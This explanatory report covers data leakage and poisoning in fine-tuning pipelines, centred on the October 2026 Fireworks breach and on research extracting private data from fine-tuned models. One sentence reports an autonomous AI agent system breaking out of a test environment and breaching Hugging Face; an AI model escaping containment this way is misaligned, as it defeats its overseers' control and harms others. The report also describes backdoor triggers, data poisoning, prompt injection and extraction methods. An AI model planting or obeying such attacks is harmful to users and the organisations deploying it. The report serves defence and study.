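# Data leakage and data poisoning when organisations fine-tune AI models on private data

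## How organisations fine-tune models on private data, and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies, hospitals, banks and public bodies use it to fit a general language model to their own work, and the data they choose is often private, such as customer emails, contracts, source code, medical notes or records of an AI agent's work. This data can leak from the systems that handle it before training or from the trained model. Bad data can also enter the training set and change what the model does for everyone who uses it.

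### What training does to a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, the numbers inside it, of which a large model has many billions. At each position in a training text, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave the actual next token and records an error, called the loss, of −ln *p*. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose one support reply reads "your refund will arrive within nine days", and the model gave "nine" a probability of 0.02. The loss at that point is about 3.9. After a few passes over the data, the model may give "nine" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of about 0.5.

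Predicting any part of the training text correctly lowers the loss, whether that part is the refund rule the company wants the model to learn or the phone number in a customer's signature. A fine-tuned model can therefore reveal details that nobody meant it to store. Fine-tuning also treats all the text it receives as correct, so someone who can edit that text can alter how the model behaves.

Organisations usually start from a base model that someone else has already trained, often an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. Most fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than the example Lorica (2026) describes in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, took the open-weight model Qwen, continued its general training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens that included legal, regulatory and news text, and then put it through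 several rounds of more specific training. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, though the company's technology chief puts the cost of the whole two-year effort at roughly $40 million.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. A method that needs fewer resources keeps the base model fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the organisation stores and loads separately. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. LoRA adds the product of two smaller matrices, *BA*, to a weight matrix *W*, and trains only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, where *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the two together hold 65,536, under half a percent of that. Because adapters are so small, many can share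 one base model. Bordeaux, in *Fireworks AI*, reports that Cresta, which sells AI tools to call centres, runs thousands of adapters on a single base model and can send each request to a different one.

Adapters may also store less of the training data word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a research survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites a 2022 comparison by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which training only the model's final layer carried the highest risk and adapters carried a lower one. The comparison is several model generations old, and the survey lists as an open question whether findings about memorisation in general training also apply to fine-tuned models.

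The risks also depend on the form of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the organisation supplies example answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. In training on feedback or rewards, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Private text then has a less direct role, because it may appear in the questions or influence the scores without being the target the model must match. In work on code-writing models, Pappu and colleagues found that data memorised during supervised fine-tuning mostly survived later training on human feedback, but found little sign that the model memorised the feedback data. Xiong and colleagues, who summarise this work in their survey, describe research on this point as limited. Using scores offers less protection against tampering, because whoever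 controls them decides which behaviour the training strengthens.

### Why organisations do it, and how many do

The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, leaving the weights unchanged. Retrieval suits facts that change, because updating or deleting a document takes effect with the next question. The software can also check whether the user is allowed to open each document. It can't make this check on what a fine-tuned model's weights hold, because everyone who is allowed to query the model queries the same weights.

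Retrieval works less well when a task needs a skill or style that the base model lacks. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own programming system, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that models using retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Adding agents and extra tools raised the strongest commercial models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI then fine-tuned its own model. Many systems combine the two methods, using fine-tuning for behaviour and retrieval for facts.

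In 2026 Intercom replaced the Anthropic model that wrote most of the answers for Fin, its customer-service agent, with one its own team had trained. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* gives the commercial reasons as a higher share of resolved issues, faster replies and lower cost. The gain in quality was modest. On the company's own benchmarks, which VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reproduces, the new model resolved 73.1% of issues without a human, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At around two million conversations a week, speed and price probably matter at least as much as quality.

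How common fine-tuning is depends on whether one counts organisations or traffic. Most organisations that build with AI do not fine-tune. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 57% said their organisation does not. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working agents. Fourteen used unmodified models, five used supervised fine-tuning and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated whenever the base model changes. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that large companies have been moving away from fine-tuning, but that startups frequently deploy fine-tuned open models.

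OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, although the software firm Tessl points out that it was still recommending fine-tuning to companies in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

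Traffic figures, by contrast, suggest heavy use of specialised models. Fireworks (2026), a supplier that trains and runs open models for other companies, announced in July that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, 95% of them from specialised models. It made this claim in a funding announcement, and its customers are the companies that want such models. Databricks, a data-platform company, has a broader measure. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models' share of the enterprise tokens Databricks tracks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The index covers over 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Organisations can use an open model without fine-tuning it, so the figure is better evidence of how many could fine-tune than of how many do. Most likely, a minority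 of organisations fine-tune but account for a lot of use, and the work is moving from the big closed laboratories to open models and specialist suppliers.

### One batch of support emails

A software company might fine-tune a model on 50,000 answered support emails so that it can draft replies to customers. Many people would handle those emails before the model wrote its first reply.

Fine-tuning starts with collecting data. For example, an engineer might export emails from the helpdesk system. Support staff and the helpdesk's supplier can already read these emails, and the export gives the data team access too. More people can alter the data than it might seem, because anyone who writes to the support address adds text to the future training set.

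Next, scripts clean the data by stripping out signatures, spam and duplicates, and try to remove names, addresses and account numbers. The engineers who run the scripts can read and change everything, and one bad line of code can affect every example. Doyle explains in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Intercom trains on Fin's own conversations with customers, leaves out those between customers and human support staff, and removes direct and indirect identifiers before training. The company still treats the cleaned data as subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is prudent, because a detail that the scripts leave in may still identify someone. Removing duplicates also reduces how much memorised text a model produces. In a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Xiong and colleagues cite, models trained without that step produced ten times as much.

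Then people, often contractors, label the examples. They mark the good replies, rewrite the poor ones or choose the better of two. They have to read the emails to do this, and the model is trained to imitate what they write.

If the company does not train the model itself, it uploads the file to a fine-tuning provider, an outside company that stores the data, runs the training or serves the finished model. Some of the provider's staff can then read the emails, and so can anyone who steals an access key. Anyone whose key permits writing can also replace the file. The provider may keep its copy for a long time. Under the July 2026 version of OpenAI's enterprise terms, preserved by ConductAtlas, OpenAI keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. Intercom trains and hosts its models in its own account on Amazon's cloud, so fewer outsiders have access to the data, though some still do.

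During training, the software reads every email, usually several times. The engineers who run it can read the data and change the settings, the mixture of examples or the scoring. The maker of the base model also influences training, because it starts from the weights the maker published.

The run also produces checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different moments so that engineers can resume a failed run or pick the best version. A checkpoint can hold whatever the model has memorised from the emails, even though it doesn't store the emails themselves. Anyone who copies one can query it indefinitely on their own machines, where the company can't see what they do. An attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint can also replace it with a different model. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference has separate commands for granting and withdrawing access to a checkpoint. If a company guards the training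 file but leaves old checkpoints in a shared folder, its private data can still leak.

Once the model is in service, customers and staff can send it questions and read its answers, which depend on the weights. They cannot open the training file or edit the weights. The provider's operators can edit the weights, and they also decide which adapter handles each request, so a routing mistake could send one client's users to another client's adapter.

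The system logs what happens. An agent's log, called an agent trace, records what the agent read, wrote and did during a task. It often contains new private material, such as emails, customer records that the agent looked up, and error messages. Engineers read these logs, and an outside monitoring company may too. Such records are now routine. In LangChain's survey, 89% of organisations had some way of observing their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps. Each user determines part of a log's content, because the log includes what they type.

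Finally, the logs become training data for the next round. Intercom describes its past interactions as part of a "flywheel" for producing better models. This means that a stranger's message in March can be training text in June, and it also makes withdrawing data awkward. Intercom's customers can opt out at any time, and Doyle writes that the company will then stop using their data to create training data, but he does not mention retraining existing models.

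### Leakage and poisoning

Leakage occurs when private training data reaches someone who has no right to it. Leakage from the pipeline, through a stolen file or an open storage folder, is an ordinary data breach. Leakage from the model depends on memorisation, which means that the weights store particular training examples in a way that lets someone reproduce or recognise them. Researchers often test for memorisation by giving the model the opening of a training example and checking whether it continues with the exact words that followed. Xiong and colleagues report that memorisation increases with model size and increases steeply with the number of times a text appears in the data.

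Extraction is the recovery of training data, such as a customer's address, from a model's output. Membership inference yields less. The attacker already has a record and judges from the model's behaviour, such as an unusually low loss on that record, whether it was in the training data. This can still do harm. If the training set consists of letters to a debt-advice service, an attacker who learns that someone's letter was in it learns that the person was in debt.

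Leakage from a fine-tuned model is a different problem from an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot, though people often confuse the two. The employee sends the secret to the chatbot's supplier in a prompt, which can happen without any training. A company that forbids this can still have a fine-tuned model that reproduces customer records. The two problems overlap only if the supplier later trains on the conversation.

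Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, distinguishes targeted attacks, which produce an output the attacker has chosen, from untargeted ones, which make the model worse in general. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the planted behaviour appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A support model with a backdoor might answer thousands of test questions properly but approve any refund request that contains a certain odd phrase. Testers who do not know the phrase are unlikely to come across it. The attacker may not need much data, and Anand cites a finding that 250 documents can be enough.

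Prompt injection resembles data poisoning but does not change the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The effect normally ends once that text is out of the model's input, whereas poisoned training data alters the weights and can affect every later user. The same email can do both if it misleads the model when it arrives and the logs containing it are later used for training.

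### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ mainly in what they can reach.

- A thief breaks into the organisation or its provider and takes training files, checkpoints or access keys. No knowledge of AI is necessary. Intruders stole training data from Fireworks in this way in October 2026.
- An outside user has only the right to ask the model questions, and tries to extract training data through them or to establish whose records the company trained on.
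- A colleague is a legitimate user inside the organisation who may not open the payroll or legal files, but can question an assistant that learned from them. It may take no ill will, only an ordinary question with an answer that is too good.
- The maker of a base model, or someone who republishes an altered copy, can prepare the weights before anyone downloads them, so that the model later gives up the data that its new owner trains it on.
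- A contributor of data writes something that ends up in the training set. Customers, contractors and users who rate answers all qualify, and most of them never see the rest of the data.
- An insider works on the pipeline with proper credentials, and can copy the data, alter it or change how the training scores it.

Encryption and careful key management protect against the thief, but not against the outside user or the colleague, who are allowed to query the model.

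## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026: training data stolen from a supplier

In October 2026 intruders broke into the fine-tuning provider Fireworks and took data belonging to some of its customers. Three customers have since described their losses: Cursor, which makes an AI code editor; Notion, which makes workplace software; and Uber. The intruders used stolen credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that software accepts as proof of identity) rather than extracting data from a model. Cursor has given the most detailed account, describing how the attack moved from a store of training data to the company's internal tools and then to its users' computers.

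### Two intrusions in three weeks

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and three days later it published a first bulletin. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises what the company knew then. The intruder had reached environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had used these variables to hold API keys and tokens for jobs that test models. An API key is a string of characters that lets one program use another company's service. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that the intruder had reached anyone's models, datasets or training data.

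The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used that access to enter the machines and run a program, which exposed more customer data. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Tens of thousands of files were stolen, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

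Fireworks published a much longer list of losses on 9 November, after investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks had examined the first intrusion. The list now included account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The secrets were stored credentials. The intruders did not get payment card numbers because Fireworks doesn't keep them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), the company also reported no impact on its service for running models, its Training SDK (a toolkit for customers who write their own training code) or a product called Nexus. Fireworks has not explained how the intruders first obtained its internal credentials.

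Fireworks blames at least the first intrusion on a criminal group that practises "LLMjacking", which means stealing access to language models and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's incident responders had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Bot Mutiny could not check Fireworks' attribution. If it is right, the intruders were probably looking for keys more than for training data, but the training data was still at risk because some of it contained keys.

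### From a training bucket to a malicious extension

Cursor's editor includes agents that read, write and run code. The company shared records of the agents' work with Fireworks through a cloud storage area called a bucket. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes what the attacker did.

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed it. It may have been among the stored secrets in Fireworks' first bulletin, though that is a guess.
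2. The key opened the bucket, and the attacker copied agent traces from it. Most dated from 2025. All came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, which meant that Cursor had permission to train on them. The key allowed reading only, so the attacker could not change the files.
3. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online software services that Cursor itself uses.
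4. Those services held archived source code, some customer support data and emails, usage figures and summaries of some agent conversations. They also held more credentials, which users had sent to Cursor's support team.
5. On 29 October the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal data to plant malicious copies of the Claude Code extension, an add-on from Anthropic that brings its coding agent into an editor. The attacker put them on the cache from which Cursor serves extensions to its users. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

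Credentials from users' coding sessions gave access to Cursor's own tools, which is a little surprising. The simplest explanation is that some of the sessions belonged to Cursor's engineers, who presumably use their own product, but Cursor's account does not confirm or rule this out.

Cursor reported that fewer than 0.05% of users not using Privacy Mode had traces exposed, and that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. It did not give the totals behind these percentages, which equate to fewer than 500 per million of those users and fewer than 100 per million customers. These figures are a poor guide to the harm because the attacker needed only one working credential to get from each system to the next.

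Cursor also says the attacker did not reach the prompts and code of people in Privacy Mode, customers' code repositories, live requests to models, the production systems or any other extension in the marketplace. The attacker never got into the separate system Cursor uses to release its editor, and did not obtain the keys that sign those releases. That separation probably limited the damage more than anything else, because a malicious update to the editor could have reached far more than 5,000 people.

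The attacker tampered with software and did not poison a model. They replaced a genuine extension, which is an ordinary program on a developer's computer, with a harmful one. The weights of Anthropic's Claude models and the data used to train them did not change. Cursor removed the files, rebuilt its marketplace and told users how to clean their machines, warning that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. An organisation with a poisoned model would have to retrain or replace it. The same theft could have led to poisoning if Cursor's key had allowed writing as well as reading, because the attacker could then have edited traces that were waiting to become training data.

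### What Notion and Uber lost

A customer may not learn for days what a supplier has lost, as happened to Notion. According to Notion (2026), Fireworks told it on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, in which Notion found only made-up test material. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning. On 4 November it deleted everything it kept at Fireworks, but this did not remove the copies the intruders already held. Two days later Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data. On 8 November Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI assistant.

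The leak affected under 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of these, the transcripts were not labelled with the author or workspace. The contents of a chat can still identify its author, and Notion advised affected customers to treat the contents as exposed and to replace any password or key they had pasted in. Notion had used Fireworks to run open models and to sort chats by type for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion does not mention training. A provider can therefore accumulate the kind of text used for fine-tuning even when no one is fine-tuning a model.

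Uber lost the most sensitive records. Its notice to affected people, dated 10 November, does not name the provider, but Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reports that Uber confirmed it was Fireworks. According to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story about the notice, Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, Uber cut its data connections, and by 13 October Uber had established that the intruder had reached personal information. David, who also cites the notice, dates the access to 7 October. That was a day after Fireworks found the misuse and began to contain it, so at least some of the stolen credentials must still have worked.

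Uber notified 149,346 people, according to an Oregon filing reported by TechCrunch and cited in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). The data included images of driving licences, names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) adds that Uber had created the storage area for its supplier's work, and that the stolen credentials opened no other Uber systems. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but they did not go off because the intruder logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials. As of the notice, Uber had not identified any misuse of the data.

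Stan points out that it is unclear why a company that runs AI models held driving licences. So Cursor is the only one of the three customers known to have lost data it had set aside for possible training. All three point to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused their losses.

### Why agent traces hold secrets

People who clean training text tend to look for names and addresses. Agent traces also need to be searched for credentials, because agents have to use them to do their job. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program can't connect to its database. The agent opens the configuration file, which contains the database password. It runs the program, and the error message includes the full connection address with the password inside it. It may then print the environment variables, which could include keys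 for several other services. The trace records all of these credentials, even though the developer typed none of them and may never have seen them on the screen.

An ordinary chat log captures much less than an agent's trace. Notion's transcripts left out the results of tool calls, which are what comes back when an agent opens a file or runs a command, so secrets could get in mainly when a user pasted them or the assistant repeated them. Cursor's traces, by contrast, came from agents working inside people's software projects.

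The parts of a trace that contain secrets are also useful for training. An agent learns to repair a failed connection from examples that show the configuration, the error and the fix. Deleting every tool result would remove most of the danger, but also much of what the agent could learn. It is better to replace each secret with a placeholder and keep the rest, provided that the software can find the secrets. Any secret it misses can leak from the file itself, if a thief reads it, or from a model trained on the file, which may memorise it.

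Keys can be changed and revoked, unlike a date of birth, a private conversation or a set of model weights. Cursor sent affected team administrators a list of the keys to change and asked the issuing services to revoke them.

Stolen weights are themselves a data leak because they can contain memorised training data. Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs, or only some of a model's files. An unfinished checkpoint will usually work, though it may have memorised less than the final version because it has seen the data fewer times. A large model with files missing may not run at all. An adapter is much easier to steal whole because it is so much smaller. A base model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas an adapter for it might take up roughly half a gigabyte. If the base model is open, the thief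 can download it for free and query the two together unobserved. None of the published accounts reports that anyone has recovered training data from the weights taken from Fireworks.

### Which controls would have broken the chain

None of the companies has published a test of what would have stopped the attack, so the judgements that follow are inferences from their accounts of it, mainly Cursor's.

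Redaction at capture means removing secrets when the software records a trace, before anyone stores or shares it. If it had worked perfectly, the attacker would have had some users' old coding sessions but no way into Cursor's tools. Cursor says the credentials "had not been redacted", which suggests that it was already redacting and missed some. Such misses are hard to avoid entirely. Scanning software easily recognises keys from the large services, which often begin with a fixed prefix, but it can miss a password that somebody made up, because it looks like any other word. Redaction therefore reduces the number of secrets in a store, but an attacker needs only one. Cursor has since extended its scanning to all its code repositories and to other internal data.

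Most of the traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old in October 2026, and some of the credentials in them still worked. A rule that deleted traces after 90 days would have removed most of them before the attacker arrived. If the credentials had expired after a day, the attacker could not have used the remaining traces to get any further. Deletion makes work harder for the people who train models, because they reuse old data whenever they move to a new base model and need it to work out why a model behaves as it does. Expiring credentials doesn't cause this problem, and it probably offers the most protection for the least trouble of all the controls here.

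Cursor had made the stolen key read-only, which protected the traces from alteration but not from copying. A key that opened only the files needed for one training job, and stopped working when the job ended, would have exposed less. Cursor could also have restricted the key so that it worked only from Fireworks' own machines. It has now added such restrictions for its suppliers where it can. They would have stopped an attacker who used the key from elsewhere, but might have failed against someone working from inside Fireworks, as the intruder of 24 October was. Uber's alerts did not go off, which points to a similar weakness, since a system that looks only for unknown users will miss a thief with a known user's credentials. An alert on unusually large downloads might have caught the theft.

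Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers once it has processed them. DoNews reports that Fireworks applies it by default to the same three products on which it found no impact, and that the company has no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs from them. This is mildly encouraging, since intruders can't steal what a provider no longer has. But most fine-tuning starts with a stored file, and the promise didn't cover the datasets that customers had uploaded. After the breach, Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service uploading and downloading of datasets for training and for batch jobs, in which a model processes a whole file of requests. The promise would not have protected Cursor's traces, because Cursor stored them itself and gave Fireworks a key.

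Many contracts also include a promise not to train on the customer's data. This addresses the concern that the customer's text will end up in someone else's model, but it does not protect the data from theft. A company checking a supplier's terms should ask separately what the supplier may do with the data, how long it keeps the data, and who could get at it in the meantime.

Customer-held encryption keys would most likely not have stopped the attacker from reading the traces. Under this arrangement, the customer encrypts its stored data and controls the key that decrypts it, so anyone who steals a disk or a raw backup cannot read the data. But the storage system automatically decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them, and the attacker had Cursor's valid access key. Customer-held encryption keys would still have let Cursor cut off all access in one step and given it a record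 of each decryption.

In principle, a hardware enclave closes that gap. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted while it works, so even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program it is running. The customer's key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only to that program. If Cursor and Fireworks had used this setup, the stolen access key would have fetched only encrypted files, and an intruder on the training machines could not have read the data in memory. However, this is the most demanding option on the list. Engineers can't look at the examples when a training run goes wrong, and the program inside the enclave has to be trustworthy. The finished model can still memorise its training data.

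The remaining option is for an organisation to train in its own cloud account, as Intercom does. Cursor already kept the traces in its own storage. If it had also trained the model in its own account, it would have had no reason to give an outside company a key to the bucket, and this attack could not have started.

However, self-hosting moves the risk to the organisation's own security, which may be worse than the supplier's. This case offers some support for that concern, because Cursor's own tools proved vulnerable once the attacker had a few old credentials. An organisation using a private cloud account also still depends on the supplier that rents it the machines, and the second intrusion at Fireworks began at a company from which Fireworks rented machines.

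A July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models and datasets, also shows that a company can lose internal data from infrastructure it runs itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models were responsible after breaking out of a test environment. The Fireworks intrusion also reached both datasets and working credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, which matters because many organisations fine-tune models they download there.

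But a supplier is a more rewarding target than most of its customers. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and one set of internal credentials gave access to data from several of them. If those companies had trained separately, a thief would have had to break into each one to get the same data. An organisation that already keeps its data in a well-defended cloud account is probably safer training there, because no additional company then holds the data. A small company with no security staff may do better with a supplier, as long as it sends little data, deletes it early and issues keys that expire.

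## Recovering emails and phone numbers by querying a fine-tuned model

The intruders at Fireworks took stored files, but an attacker can also extract private data from the fine-tuned model. Researchers have measured how often this works by fine-tuning models on emails, medical records and source code, then trying to recover the private details.

### Phone numbers from the Enron emails

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports one of the clearest tests, using emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in scandal in 2001. The emails later became public. The training set combined 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 target emails, each containing a phone number. Of the target emails, 1,000 appeared once. The rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 emails in each group.

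The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, using LoRA adapters. Training made three passes over the data, so each model processed an email three times even if it appeared only once in the data. For the attack, the researchers gave each model the text that came before a phone number and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. They counted an attempt as successful only if every digit was correct.

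| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

With 250 emails at each level, these rates can be off by a few percentage points, so Llama's small dip at four copies is probably due to chance.

The figures for emails that appeared only once in the training set may overstate what fine-tuning added. Al Sahili and colleagues give no results for the models before fine-tuning, and both base models may well have been trained on the Enron emails, which have been public for two decades. People also repeat their signatures, so a phone number in one target email could appear in other emails in the training set. These problems are less likely to explain why success rose with repetition, because the number of copies was the only planned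 difference between the groups. Qwen's success rate rose by about 50 percentage points between one copy and five.

An attacker who gets a phone number from the model still doesn't know whether it is correct. Al Sahili and colleagues used membership inference to check such guesses and compared several ways of scoring them. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the number. Between a random correct guess and a random wrong one, the correct guess had the higher probability about 91% of the time, on both Qwen and Llama. A classifier that used only the words, without the model, ranked the correct guess higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More elaborate scores were not reliably better. One reached 93% on Qwen but only 87% on Llama.

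Scoring was much less useful for choosing among several candidates. The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo, an older model that they had not fine-tuned, by generating 20 continuations of each opening and ranking them. Ranking by plain probability put the exact training text first 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. So a membership score mainly helps an attacker decide which answers to believe, and does little to produce better ones.

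### Why the right digits come out

As fine-tuning lowers the loss on an email, it raises the probability of each token in it. The probability of a whole phone number is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose a training email ends with "call me on 713 555 0142", and the model splits the number into four tokens. Houston's area code is 713, so a base model might find it fairly likely in an Enron email, but it has no basis for predicting the digits that follow. With invented figures, the change might look like this:

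| Next piece | Probability before training | Probability after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 713 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 555 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 014 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole number | 0.00000004 | 0.48 |

The chance of generating the phone number rises from one in 25 million to nearly one in two. An attacker who always takes the most probable token can succeed at lower odds, because each correct token only has to be more probable than the alternatives. There are a thousand possible three-digit groups, so a probability of 0.05 is enough if no other group has a higher one. A number can therefore become extractable well before the model gives it a high probability.

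Training changes the probabilities of common phrases much less. A base model already predicts most of "please let me know if you have any questions", so its loss on that phrase is already low. The loss on an unfamiliar phone number is high, and since no general rule about language would lower it, training has to link those particular digits to the words around them. Each time the number appears, training corrects the model in the same direction, so five copies over three passes produce fifteen corrections, compared with three for a single copy.

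A large rise in a rare string's probability doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce it, since the string starts with a much lower probability. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found three groups of memorised passages. Some were already easy for the base model to predict. Others began with a high loss that fell quickly after one training step, and a third group began with a high loss that fell slowly.

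Some weights store more of this detail than others. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2, an older Meta model, on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects. The study looked at four matrices in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The first pair determines which earlier tokens matter, and the second pair determines what information passes along from them. With small adapters on the second pair, a membership test could tell a training report from an unseen one 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 68% for an adapter on either matrix in the first pair. Memorisation increased with adapter size until it levelled off at a rank of about 50. Earlier research found that the matrices that memorised most are also the most useful for learning a task, so an organisation can't simply leave them out of fine-tuning.

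### Names that appear only in the input

The models learned to produce the text of the Enron emails. In many business uses, however, private data appears only in what the model reads. For example, a hospital might train a model to read a report that names the patient and write a follow-up plan that doesn't. Training still changes the weights that process the report, and Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that a model fine-tuned in this way gave higher probabilities to the names in its inputs.

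The experiments covered three tasks: writing the follow-up plan for 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, filling in a fixed set of fields for 2,553 German pathology reports, and classifying about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. Most tests used Llama-3.2-1B with an adapter. The attack prompted the model with the 50 tokens that came before a name.

The models rarely reproduced real names exactly. On the discharge summaries, the fine-tuned and base models each gave the right name for the right passage once in the main run. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, the base model gave 25 correct answers and the fine-tuned model averaged 46 over five runs. But the fine-tuned model's correct answers covered about 14 different names, compared with 15 for the base model. On the synthetic financial documents, extraction of personal data rose from 10.0%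 before fine-tuning to 11.3% after.

Szep and colleagues also counted every output that matched any name in the dataset, whether or not it belonged to that passage. The base model produced 719 different names, while the fine-tuned model averaged 1,081, with individual runs ranging from 343 to 2,014. Many matches must be coincidences, because the base model had never trained on the hospital's private records. A differently worded prompt drew 17,725 names from the fine-tuned model, but the same prompt drew 17,282 from the base model, so nearly all of them probably came from what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues nevertheless take the 17,725 names as a sign that the simpler attack underestimates memorisation.

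The study's findings on what affects leakage are less tidy than the Enron results:

- **Frequency.** The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it came out. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher.
- **Language.** English and Spanish documents leaked more than German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by two to four percentage points. This test used only the synthetic data.
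- **Task.** Earlier research had found more memorisation when models learned to write long text than when they learned to classify it. Here the classification data leaked most and the pathology reports least. The datasets differed in many other ways, so this says little about the effect of the task itself.
- **Model size.** Larger models produced more correct names even before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights gave 51 before and 40 after. Fine-tuning tended to increase leakage in models below 4 billion weights, but not consistently in those with 8 to 12 billion.

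The weak effect of frequency seems to contradict the Enron experiment. One likely reason is that Al Sahili and colleagues repeated whole emails, so the same words came before the same phone number every time. A surname spread across many hospital reports follows different words in each. The names were also never part of the answers the model learned to write. Together, the results suggest that data in the inputs poses a real risk, but a much smaller one than data in the training targets.

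### Source code

Company code contains many repeated passages, such as standard file headers, settings and blocks that programmers copy between files. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open model StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files, which they had screened against the model's original training data. They gave each fine-tuned model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

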